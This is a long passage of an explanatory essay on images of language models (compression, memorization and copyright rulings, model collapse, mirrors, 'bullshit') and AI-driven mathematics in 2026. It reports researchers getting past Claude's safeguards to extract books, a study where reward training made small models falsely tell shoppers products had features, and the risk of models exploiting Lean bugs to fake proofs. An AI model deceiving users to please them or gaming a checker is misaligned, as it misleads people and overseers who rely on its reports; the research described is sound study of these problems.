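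Arithmetic coding reaches these lengths almost exactly. The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability, so "Paris" gets a slice 1/64 wide. The sender then divides the "Paris" slice among the possible second tokens in the same way, and so on. After four tokens the slice is 1/64 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/4,096 wide, and 12 or 13 binary digits are enough to pick out a number inside it. The receiver runs the same model, finds the slice that contains the number, reads off "Paris", and repeats this within each slice until it has the whole sentence.

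The score that pretraining lowers is the same quantity in different units, so the 1.61 for "mug" equals 2.32 bits. Training a model to predict the next token therefore also trains it to compress text.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss, Hutter and colleagues measured how well this works. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, reduced Hutter's gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size. The common program gzip reduced it to 32.3%, or 48.1% when limited to chunks as short as the model's. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so some of this was probably recall. But Chinchilla also compressed speech recordings and patches of photographs, which its training text is unlikely to have contained, better than the formats designed for them. It reduced the photographs to under half their size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG.

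But the receiver also needs the model, and Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. Together, the model and the compressed gigabyte are about 140 times the size of the original, so Chinchilla could not win Hutter's prize, which counts the size of the program. Compressing text this way is only worthwhile for someone with terabytes of it.

These files are lossless, unlike Chiang's JPEG, because the code in the file supplies whatever the model failed to predict. His metaphor describes the model alone, without the code. The mathematics doesn't determine how much of the training text the model retains, but it does imply that training favors anything that makes text more predictable, whether a rule or a stored passage.

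### What a good compression leaves out

A lossy format should discard what its users need least. A JPEG drops variations of color that the eye barely notices, and an MP3 drops sounds that people can't hear. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), an ICLR paper by researchers at Princeton and the company Cohere, examines whether language models are selective in a similar way. It estimates how much information a model's activations keep about the incoming text, called complexity, and how much they hold about the text that follows, called expressivity, then divides expressivity by complexity. The ratio approaches 1 when the model has discarded everything that doesn't help it predict.

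They could follow this in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish snapshots taken during training. The 7-billion-parameter version first gained information about what comes next. Then, as its prediction error leveled off, it lost information about the input, and the ratio moved towards 1. The 32-billion version did the same, but the 1-billion version completed only the first phase.

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 open models on six benchmarks. Models with a higher ratio tended to score better (a correlation of 0.52). Expressivity alone had almost no relation to the scores (0.08), so shedding useless detail was what mattered. A correlation of 0.52 still leaves most of the differences between models unexplained, and the ratio did not predict how well models follow instructions.

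The measurements concern how a model processes text, so they can't show how many web pages it has stored. They do support a more favorable view of lossy compression than Chiang's. In a companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin argues that a lossless format only memorizes, whereas a lossy one has to group similar things together and so can handle new cases. He suggests that human memory works this way too, and says he remembers the shape of old friendships better than the conversations.

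### How much of the training text could fit

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much information models store. They trained small GPT-style models on strings of random tokens. Random strings can't be predicted, so a model that does better than chance on one must have memorized part of it. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits a token and 704 bits in all. The researchers calculated how many bits were needed to encode each string with the trained model's help, then subtracted that from 704 to get the number of bits the model had memorized.

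The amount a model stored rose as it was trained on more strings, then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings, however many more it was trained on. Across the models tested, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83.

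Other estimates are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, used invented biographies and found 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times. The figure fell to 1 bit when the model saw each fact 100 times, according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the random-data test of Morris and colleagues to a different set of models and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. The higher estimate is safer as an upper limit.

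At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 can store 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so it has about one bit for every 520 tokens. Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia to the equivalent of a little under three bits per token. At that rate, Llama could hold at most about one token in 1,400 word for word, even if it stored nothing else. Chiang's server had space for 1%, a much larger share.

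A language model could still have room for whole books. In the blog post *AI as a Compression Problem*, dkg estimates that a model with 100 billion parameters could hold half a million compressed books the size of *Moby-Dick*, but acknowledges that the calculation is rough. The estimate treats all 16 bits of each parameter as storage. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the total falls to about 110,000 books, and storing that many would leave no space for English grammar. What a model keeps depends on how it divides up its space.

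### Whole books in the weights

A JPEG loses detail fairly evenly, whereas language models lose almost everything from most books and almost nothing from a few. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. For each 50-token stretch of a book, they calculated the probability that a model would reproduce it exactly when given the text before it.

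On average the models had memorized very little. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, for example, had memorized about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3. But 43% of the first *Harry Potter* book lay in passages that it would reproduce exactly at least half the time, and 91% in passages it would reproduce at least once in a hundred tries. A one-in-a-hundred chance is high for a passage of 50 tokens, because a model that gave each token a probability of 90% would get the whole passage right only 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues also extracted a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from the model, and found that it had memorized George Orwell's *1984* almost completely.

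For *Harry Potter*, the figure was 25% at the once-in-a-hundred level with the 65-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, and 0.4% with Pythia, an older open model. *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, stayed below 0.4% with every model.

To make sure they weren't counting lucky guesses, the researchers tested Phi-4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only famous quotations that are all over the web, such as verses from the King James Bible. When tested on books published after their training, the Llama models also reproduced only popular quotations and boilerplate such as copyright notices.

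Commercial chatbots hold whole books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), by Ahmed and colleagues, reports extracting four complete books, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of them still under copyright in the United States. The researchers had to get around Claude's safeguards, which normally prevent this, but did not have to do so with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. Extraction did not always succeed, so an ordinary user asking about a novel is unlikely to receive its full text.

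Language models can reproduce some passages word for word, contrary to Chiang's claim that anyone looking for an exact sequence of words in ChatGPT would never find it. He even thought the blur might help content mills avoid copyright trouble. The mathematics of compression suggests why models memorize some passages. Storing a passage saves the same bits each time it appears in the training text, so storing one that appears 1,000 times saves far more than storing one that appears once. Popular books have many quotations and copies online. Cooper and colleagues expected such duplicates to matter, but they say that nobody fully understands why models memorize some texts and not others.

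### Two courts, two answers

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled within a week of each other on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics that ChatGPT repeated in response to simple questions. The regional court ruled for GEMA on November 11. It compared the output with the lyrics in the training data and, according to PwC's *LG München*, held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance. The court concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters, which made the parameters a reproduction under copyright law. It also treated the chatbot's output as an infringement. As the European Audiovisual Observatory points out, the ruling covers only nine lyrics.

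In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence the model was trained in the United Kingdom and had dropped that part of its claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It still argued that the model was itself an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected that argument on November 4. The judge said the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and is purely the product of patterns it has learned, in a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025).

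The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had nine texts and matching output before it. In London, Getty acknowledged that the weights do not store its pictures, as Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains, so the judge was not asked to find copies in them. The models also differ, since an image model needs far more information to reproduce a photograph than a chatbot needs to reproduce a lyric of a few hundred words. Even so, image models can memorize. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred near-copies from Stable Diffusion after searching for 350,000 of the pictures that appeared most often in its training data.

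Neither decision is final. OpenAI's appeal was still open in July 2026. That month the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno over six songs including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". That ruling was not final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de. Getty has asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the EU's top court thinks Google may have to answer for copyright infringement in what its Gemini models write.

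The measurements suggest that a court should ask whether a particular model stores a particular work, since the answer varies with both. Cooper and colleagues draw a similar lesson for the United States. A company can't defend itself by pointing to a low average rate of memorization if its model has memorized the plaintiff's book, and a few memorized books don't prove the case of every author in a class action.

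### Copies of copies

OpenAI released GPT-4 a month after Chiang's essay but didn't say how it had assembled the training text, so outsiders couldn't check his prediction. His more general test has been tried more thoroughly.

The evidence in his favor comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model from Meta further on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. They called this degradation model collapse.

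Part of the cause is sampling. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions some rare subject, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 texts. The chance that none of them mentions the subject is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has nothing to learn the subject from, and neither do later generations. Rare subjects disappear first, and each model's own errors add to the loss. This closely resembles Chiang's image of photocopies of photocopies.

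However, the experiment discarded the original text after each generation, which developers have no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original and added each generation's output to it, and the models did not collapse. They also calculated the error exactly for a simple statistical model. It grew in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaced old, but never exceeded about 1.64 times its starting value when the data accumulated.

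Developers now routinely train models on synthetic data, meaning text written by models. Microsoft trained Phi-4, released in December 2024, largely on synthetic data, much of it from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, which Microsoft's researchers took as evidence that their method did more than copy GPT-4o. The JPEG metaphor doesn't explain this result, because recompressing a JPEG can't make it sharper.

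Distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's output, is a closer match for Chiang's photocopy. In January 2025, DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to write about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models on them. One copy, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, slightly below R1's 79.8%. The same small model scored only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, so it learned much more from R1's text than from its own attempts.

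AI companies protect their models' output, though Chiang had expected them to avoid training on such text because he considered it tainted. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect millions of Claude's responses for training.

Chiang's analogy leaves out selection. A photocopier doesn't sort good copies from bad ones. When a program checks a model's solutions to a problem, each verdict can provide up to one bit of information that the model did not have, and training on the correct solutions puts that information into the next model. People who filter or rewrite synthetic text do something similar with their own judgment. The photocopy comparison still holds where nobody checks the text, and Chiang's worry that unfiltered chatbot text will make the web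 a blurrier version of itself is reasonable. Most developers still rely on a great deal of human writing for pretraining. But models now write text good enough to train their successors, and Chiang said that this would make his analogy inapplicable.

### When the smallest file is a rule

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes an experiment much like Chiang's file of sums. The researchers trained a tiny network to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Within about 1,400 passes through this data, it had memorized those pairs but failed on the others. After roughly 10,000 passes, it began to get the others right as well. The researchers analyzed its inner workings and found that it had switched from looking up answers to turning each number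 into an angle and combining the angles with trigonometry, a method that works for every pair.

Researchers call this late jump grokking. Memorizing the roughly 3,830 training answers takes about 26,000 bits, at log<sub>2</sub> 113, or 6.8 bits, per answer. The rule takes the same space however many sums there are. This network had plenty of space, but a setting that penalized large parameters during training pushed it towards the rule. Without some pressure of this kind, a network can go on memorizing.

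Training on more data than a model can store can create that pressure. Morris and colleagues repeated their test with real web text in place of random strings. A model memorized the text until there was more than it could store. Beyond that point, it stored less about individual passages and got better at predicting text it had never seen. They suggest that a model that has run out of room must share information between passages, and that this shared information consists of general patterns. If they are right, the small size of the server in Chiang's analogy is the reason to expect more than blurry paraphrase. Commercial models are trained on far more text than they can store.

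GPT-3's failure with five-digit sums was good evidence about GPT-3, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, released less than two years after the essay, had learned its own method of adding. Current models can also write and run a program when a task requires an exact answer. Chiang was right that the smallest file of sums would contain a method for adding, but wrong to doubt that training on text could produce one.

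The pressure towards rules doesn't always lead a network to learn them. The taxi network with hardly any map and the orbit networks that learned Kepler's ellipses could predict their training data using a pattern narrower than the real rule. A model may have learned the rule in one subject and only a superficial approximation in another, so Chiang's suspicion about economics would need its own test.

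JPEGs also have no rules for making new pictures. An image program can fill in a missing pixel from its neighbors, and Chiang thought ChatGPT did the same with words when it described losing a sock in the style of the Declaration of Independence. That may explain the sock passage, but it is a poor explanation of how the clock network correctly computed sums it had never seen, or of how models found proofs in 2026.

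The blurry JPEG metaphor describes what a model knows, but an agent's behavior also depends on the tools and the goal that people give it. The metaphor could therefore mislead readers into thinking that a model is as inert as a JPEG, which does nothing until someone opens it. A model that has kept the gist of how to break into a server, but lost the name of whoever described the method, is still enough for an agent to work from.

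## Cultural technologies, mirrors and bullshit: three further images

Chiang meant the lossy copy as a reason to think less of ChatGPT. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues accept that language models are "lossy JPEGs" of their training data, but point out that prices, election results and government statistics are lossy too, and that modern societies could not run without them. The four researchers, a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist, think language models belong with these, and with writing, print and libraries.

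### A catalog, a market or a bureaucracy

A baker who buys flour doesn't need to know about the drought or the rail strike that made it scarce. As the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, the price sums all that up. It leaves out nearly every detail, sometimes including important ones such as the harm from carbon emissions. In an example from Farrell and colleagues, central banks reduced the economy to a few variables, paid little attention to the housing market and so allowed the trouble that broke out in 2008 to build up.

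On this view, a language model does for written culture what prices do for the economy. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into the training text, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. That makes the model a social technology. It is also a cultural technology, which *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) defines as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another.

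Farrell and colleagues write that comparing AI to earlier cultural technologies implies a greater potential impact, since print helped to bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They expect AI's effects to be unlike those of steam or electricity, and models to be least accurate in rare or entirely new situations, which could make culture more uniform.

Farrell and colleagues are much firmer about agency. People talk about markets and states as if they were persons because they find them hard to think about, and Farrell and colleagues think people do the same with chatbots, the successors of characters like Hercules and Peter Rabbit. Shalizi, one of the four, says more bluntly on his blog that the models have no beliefs or intentions, cannot reason or plan, and lack even the sort of goal that a thermostat has. To him, worrying that they will become uncontrollable makes about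 as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogs going feral. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Farrell call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

The things on their list differ in this respect. A card catalog does nothing until somebody opens a drawer, while a bureaucracy can evict a family without having any wishes of its own. Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that the great systems of modern life lack intentions yet regularly look monstrous to the people they harm. The comparison with bureaucracy, if taken seriously, therefore gives readers some reason to fear AI. Something that passes on culture can also be an agent, as schoolteachers are. Whether a model can also find things out and act on them is a separate question, which Gopnik has spent years testing.

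### Gopnik's children and GPT-5

Gopnik, who studies how children learn, separates imitation, which passes on what people already know, from innovation, which requires contact with the world. She predicted that language models would be good at imitation and bad at innovation.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, tested this with everyday objects. They asked people and language models to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove for drawing a circle without a compass. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round bottom to trace. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time, adults 96%, GPT-4 76% and OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 only 9%. When asked which object goes best with a compass, GPT-4 did about as well as the adults. The results fitted the prediction, but the jump from 9% to 76% between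 two OpenAI models suggests that later models might not fit it.

The other test used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Sometimes it takes one blicket and sometimes two together, and the rule can't be looked up. Four-year-olds worked it out by playing with the machine. When Yiu and colleagues gave models such as ChatGPT and Google's PaLM a written account of what the children had done and seen, the models could not infer the rule.

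Gopnik also co-authored the retest, which went differently. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) renamed the blickets "nexioms", partly because the older experiments are widely described in the literature, and let models run their own tests. With four objects and two possible rules, there are 32 hypotheses to start from. If objects 1 and 2 light the machine together, both may be necessary or either may be enough, and further tests are needed to find out which. Success required naming exactly the right objects and the right rule.

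| | Two objects needed together | Any one object enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

In Samiei and colleagues' study, GPT-5 did better than the ordinary adults on both rules, and when it solved the harder one it took slightly fewer tests than they did (10.4 on average against 11.2). The paper describes GPT-5 as close to the adults and still below the "top" humans on the harder rule, but it defines the top humans as the people with perfect scores, which no model could have beaten.

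The retest also casts some doubt on the earlier comparison, because in 2023 the children had experimented themselves while the models were given written descriptions of experiments. In the retest, adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects 69% of the time under the harder rule, against 45% for those who only watched another person's tests.

Part of the gap remains. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) change the machine's rule partway through and argue that current models then fail to widen their set of hypotheses. They work at a company, Amigo AI, and were testing their own software, which is meant to supply the missing ability. But they report that 94% of the improvement in accuracy came from a simple four-step plan (try single objects, try combinations, reflect, verify) that didn't mention changing rules. The problem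 therefore looks more like a lack of systematic method than an inability to revise ideas.

By the end of 2026, GPT-5, then more than a year old, had discovered by experiment something it could not have learned from any text. The claim that such models only imitate was fair about ChatGPT in 2023 but is wrong now, at least for small, well-defined puzzles. Yiu and colleagues also describe children as curious and self-motivated, but these experiments can't compare children and models on those traits, because the researchers told both what to find out.

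### Vallor's mirror

In her 2024 book *The AI Mirror*, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, compares AI systems to mirrors that reflect human thought as recorded in data. A mirror can show a face in every detail without containing one. Likewise, a chatbot may write movingly about grief because grieving people have written about it, though nothing in the machine grieves. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Vallor describes an AI tool as "dark inside".

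A mirror also shows only what is in front of it, which for AI is the past, including its prejudices. A program trained on a firm's old hiring decisions will reflect whom the firm used to hire. The metaphor is most useful here because it helps people see where to look for the fault.

Vallor draws a moral from it about the word "superhuman". At a machine learning conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, why he kept warning of "superhuman" AI when the systems have no empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence. She objects that the word refers only to speed and accuracy, so anyone who accepts it has already agreed that the rest of being human matters little. She thinks this devalues people's agency, whether the speaker is promoting AI or warning about it. Bender had made a similar objection when Altman called people stochastic parrots.

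This doesn't answer Bengio's fear of losing control of AI, because control depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it feels. A chess program can win without enjoying chess. Vallor agrees that powerful and unreliable systems urgently need governing, which is most of what Bengio wants. The mirror metaphor also implies that a model originates nothing and acts only in response to a person. Neither is true of a model that plans its own tests and learns from them which objects are nexioms.

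Her moral point still holds, and I suspect it would matter more if the machines got better. If a system beat every doctor at diagnosis, patients might still want somebody in the room who knows what it is to be afraid. Hospital managers who had come to think of doctors as slow diagnostic machines would have trouble seeing why.

### Bullshit, and an attempt to measure it

Farrell and colleagues attribute hallucinations to models having "no conception of truth and falsity". Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, had already argued in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that when ChatGPT gets something wrong it is bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word, rather than lying or hallucinating.

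Frankfurt's liar cares about the truth because he wants to lead people away from it, while the bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. According to a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the bullshitter hides "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues argue that a program cannot be concerned with truth, and that ChatGPT's designers made it to produce text that appears to be. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which is indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead people about what one is doing, and say that ChatGPT clearly meets at least one of the definitions.

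Bullshit need not be false, so a model could be right every time and still be bullshitting. The thesis therefore puts no limit on capability. The soft version requires no agency, but the hard version requires a good deal, since only something with an aim can hide it.

*ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) makes the best objection, arguing that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply without an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a part is indifferent to whether the lines are true, and nobody calls that bullshit. Routledge adds that a model can track truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the likeliest word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the true one. Both can go wrong, a compass near the poles and a model often where the training text is thin. Routledge would prefer narrower insults for particular faults,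 such as "botsplaining" for confident explanations with no basis.

Indifference to truth can be measured, more or less, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried. They compared what a model claims with what it "believes". For the belief, they put the statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability, *p*, that it gave to the answer "true". For the claim, *y*, they recorded 1 if the model told the user that the statement was true and 0 if it said it was false. Their Bullshit Index is

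BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. Take four statements to which a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it tells the user that the first two are true and the others false, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it says the reverse, it is lying, r is −1, and the index is again 0, because a liar's claims depend on his beliefs too. If it affirms one likely statement and one unlikely one and denies the other two, r is 0 and the index is 1.

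The main experiment used 3,600 simulated shopping scenes. In each, a customer wants a product with some feature, such as a high-resolution screen, and the assistant has been told that the cheapest item has the feature, that it lacks it, or nothing about it. Liang and colleagues compared small open models from Meta before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded them for satisfying the customer immediately.

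Before this training, Llama-3-8b claimed the feature was there in 20.9% of cases where it had no information about it and 11.8% of cases where it had information that the feature was missing. Afterwards, it did so in 84.5% and 67.9%. The index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.285. Customers were happier, and the share of answers with a perfect rating passed 80%. When asked directly, the models could still identify the truth fairly well, but they had largely stopped reporting it.

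The models were small and the researchers used a reward that encourages salesmanship, so the percentages are weak evidence about any commercial chatbot. A skeptic could also object that the "belief" is just another output. Still, the result counts against the Glasgow argument. If predicting words made a model indifferent to truth, the index should have been near its maximum before the extra training, with little room to rise. Much of the indifference came from people rewarding the model for pleasing them. Developers can change that, so the problem is more fixable than the original thesis implied.

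The experiment is awkward for Routledge as well, since something that works like an ulterior motive can get into a model through its rewards.

### What Americans say AI is like

Most people have never read these authors. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected twelve months of data between May 2023 and August 2024, asking about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like...". They sorted some 11,800 usable answers into 20 groups, first with clustering software and then by hand.

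The largest groups compared AI to a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Another 5% compared it to a library and 4% to a mirror. Together, the search engine, library and mirror groups make up nearly a fifth of the answers, and they roughly resemble the images of Gopnik and Vallor. Neither the parrot nor autocomplete has its own group, though the mirror group includes all kinds of mimicry, and one person described "a computer predicting the next word" with no understanding. Another compared AI to an uncle who is right half the time. Alarming images were rarer, with gods at 1% and thieves at 0.5%.

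Over the period, people became less likely to describe AI as a computer, search engine or mirror, and more likely to describe it as a teacher, friend or assistant. Cheng and colleagues also scored how human each answer made AI sound, by having a language model judge whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%, and a similar score for warmth rose by 41%. People who described AI as a god or a brain tended to trust it more.

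The survey ended in August 2024, before most people had used a reasoning model or an agent, so it can't show what they would write now. But the public was already moving away from the skeptics' images when those images were most famous. This wasn't because people thought AI had become more able, since the score for competence fell by 8%.

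## The mathematics of 2026 as a test of the images of copying

The parrot, autocomplete and blurry JPEG metaphors all describe a system that gives back what people have already written, whether scrambled, in its most likely form or with detail missing. Taken strongly, each implies that a language model can't produce a correct result that no person has already found. This used to be hard to test, because any impressive answer might have been in the training text, as the 2024 competition problems probably were.

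Open problems in mathematics remove most of this difficulty. If mathematicians have failed to settle a question for 80 years, the web holds no proof for a model to repeat. Convincing but wrong proofs are also easy to catch, because an author can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean rejects a proof if any step is wrong. If each line of a 17-million-line proof had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake, the chance of getting every line right would be about one in 24 million. In practice, an author, human or machine, produces a correct proof by using Lean's error messages to find and repair mistakes.

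The test can't rule out that a model copied a proof somebody had found but not published. This possibility came up in September 2026, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. According to *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman 2026), the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge think OpenAI may have used the records of their sessions with its coding agent. Navier–Stokes is therefore a poor test case.

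In a smaller test called First Proof, mathematicians posted ten problems whose solutions they had not published, and uploaded encrypted proofs that would unlock on February 13. The problems were modest, of the kind mathematicians solve on the way to a larger result, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*. AI systems at least partly solved up to eight of the ten, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

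### Points, maps and prime numbers

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid with one unit between neighbors has about 2n such pairs. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, each point away from the edge has 12 partners one unit away. Four are five steps along its row or column, and eight are three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². This makes about 6n pairs. Other spacings raise the multiple further, but extremely slowly as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than these grids, so that the number of pairs grows more slowly than n<sup>1+δ</sup> for any fixed δ above zero.

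In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong by showing that some arrangements do keep pace. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a set of open problems for testing AI, cites this as an autonomous contribution to research. Nine outside mathematicians read the argument and confirmed it, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

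The second result concerns polynomial maps, which move points by formulas built from sums and products of their coordinates. One such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches area or volume around each point. For this map the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes the original map. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that whenever a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the map. To refute it, somebody needed a polynomial map with a constant nonzero determinant that sends two different points to the same place, since no map can undo that.

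By July 2026, somebody working with Anthropic's Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. It also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, because the map can be extended to leave the extra coordinates unchanged. Anyone with some algebra can check it by multiplying out the formulas and putting in the two points. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that month, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. Three polynomials of degree up to seven in three variables have 360 coefficients in total, so even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10<sup>171</sup> combinations to try.

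The third result is a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis (1859), the most famous conjecture in mathematics. The hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero only at some well-understood points and on a single line (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A number near x is prime about one time in ln x, so adding up those chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to a given limit. Up to a trillion, the estimate is 37,607,950,281 and the true count is 37,607,912,018. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much beyond the square root of the limit, which here is a million.

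In August 2026 Jarred Sumner, a software engineer, asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to solve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed but proved something new about the zeros of the zeta function. Scientific American reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results from an internal model, including a proof that the zeros lie at most 3/8 away from the critical line. Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, says his own progress began that day and ended on November 16.

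*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's fairly specific account of who did what. He had noticed two different ideas working together in a simplified problem, and he steered Claude to the matching situation for the primes. Then, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". As an example, he describes an older argument for a related problem, which depends on counting the same zero many times. Whole numbers offer no obvious way to do that. He and Claude considered imitating it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a chain whose length is the square root of the length of the sum, so a sum of a million terms would need a thousand links. He thought this line alone would make his colleagues "fall out of their chairs".

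On November 20 he released the proof as Lean code with no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. First, the formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one, taken from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it well before. Second, the code compiles. Third, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement. Fourth, several separate checkers accepted the exported proof.

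The last ground is about the possibility that a model might exploit a bug in Lean to "prove" something false. Programmers found several such bugs during 2026. One of the checkers, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof. Its creator, Breitner, adds in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless somebody had asked it to. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 modules of the code within hours of its release (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), and another independent checker went through the whole proof in under half an hour.

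The three results involved very different amounts of human steering, and Alpöge's is at the high end. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of its October results.

### How many, and of what kind

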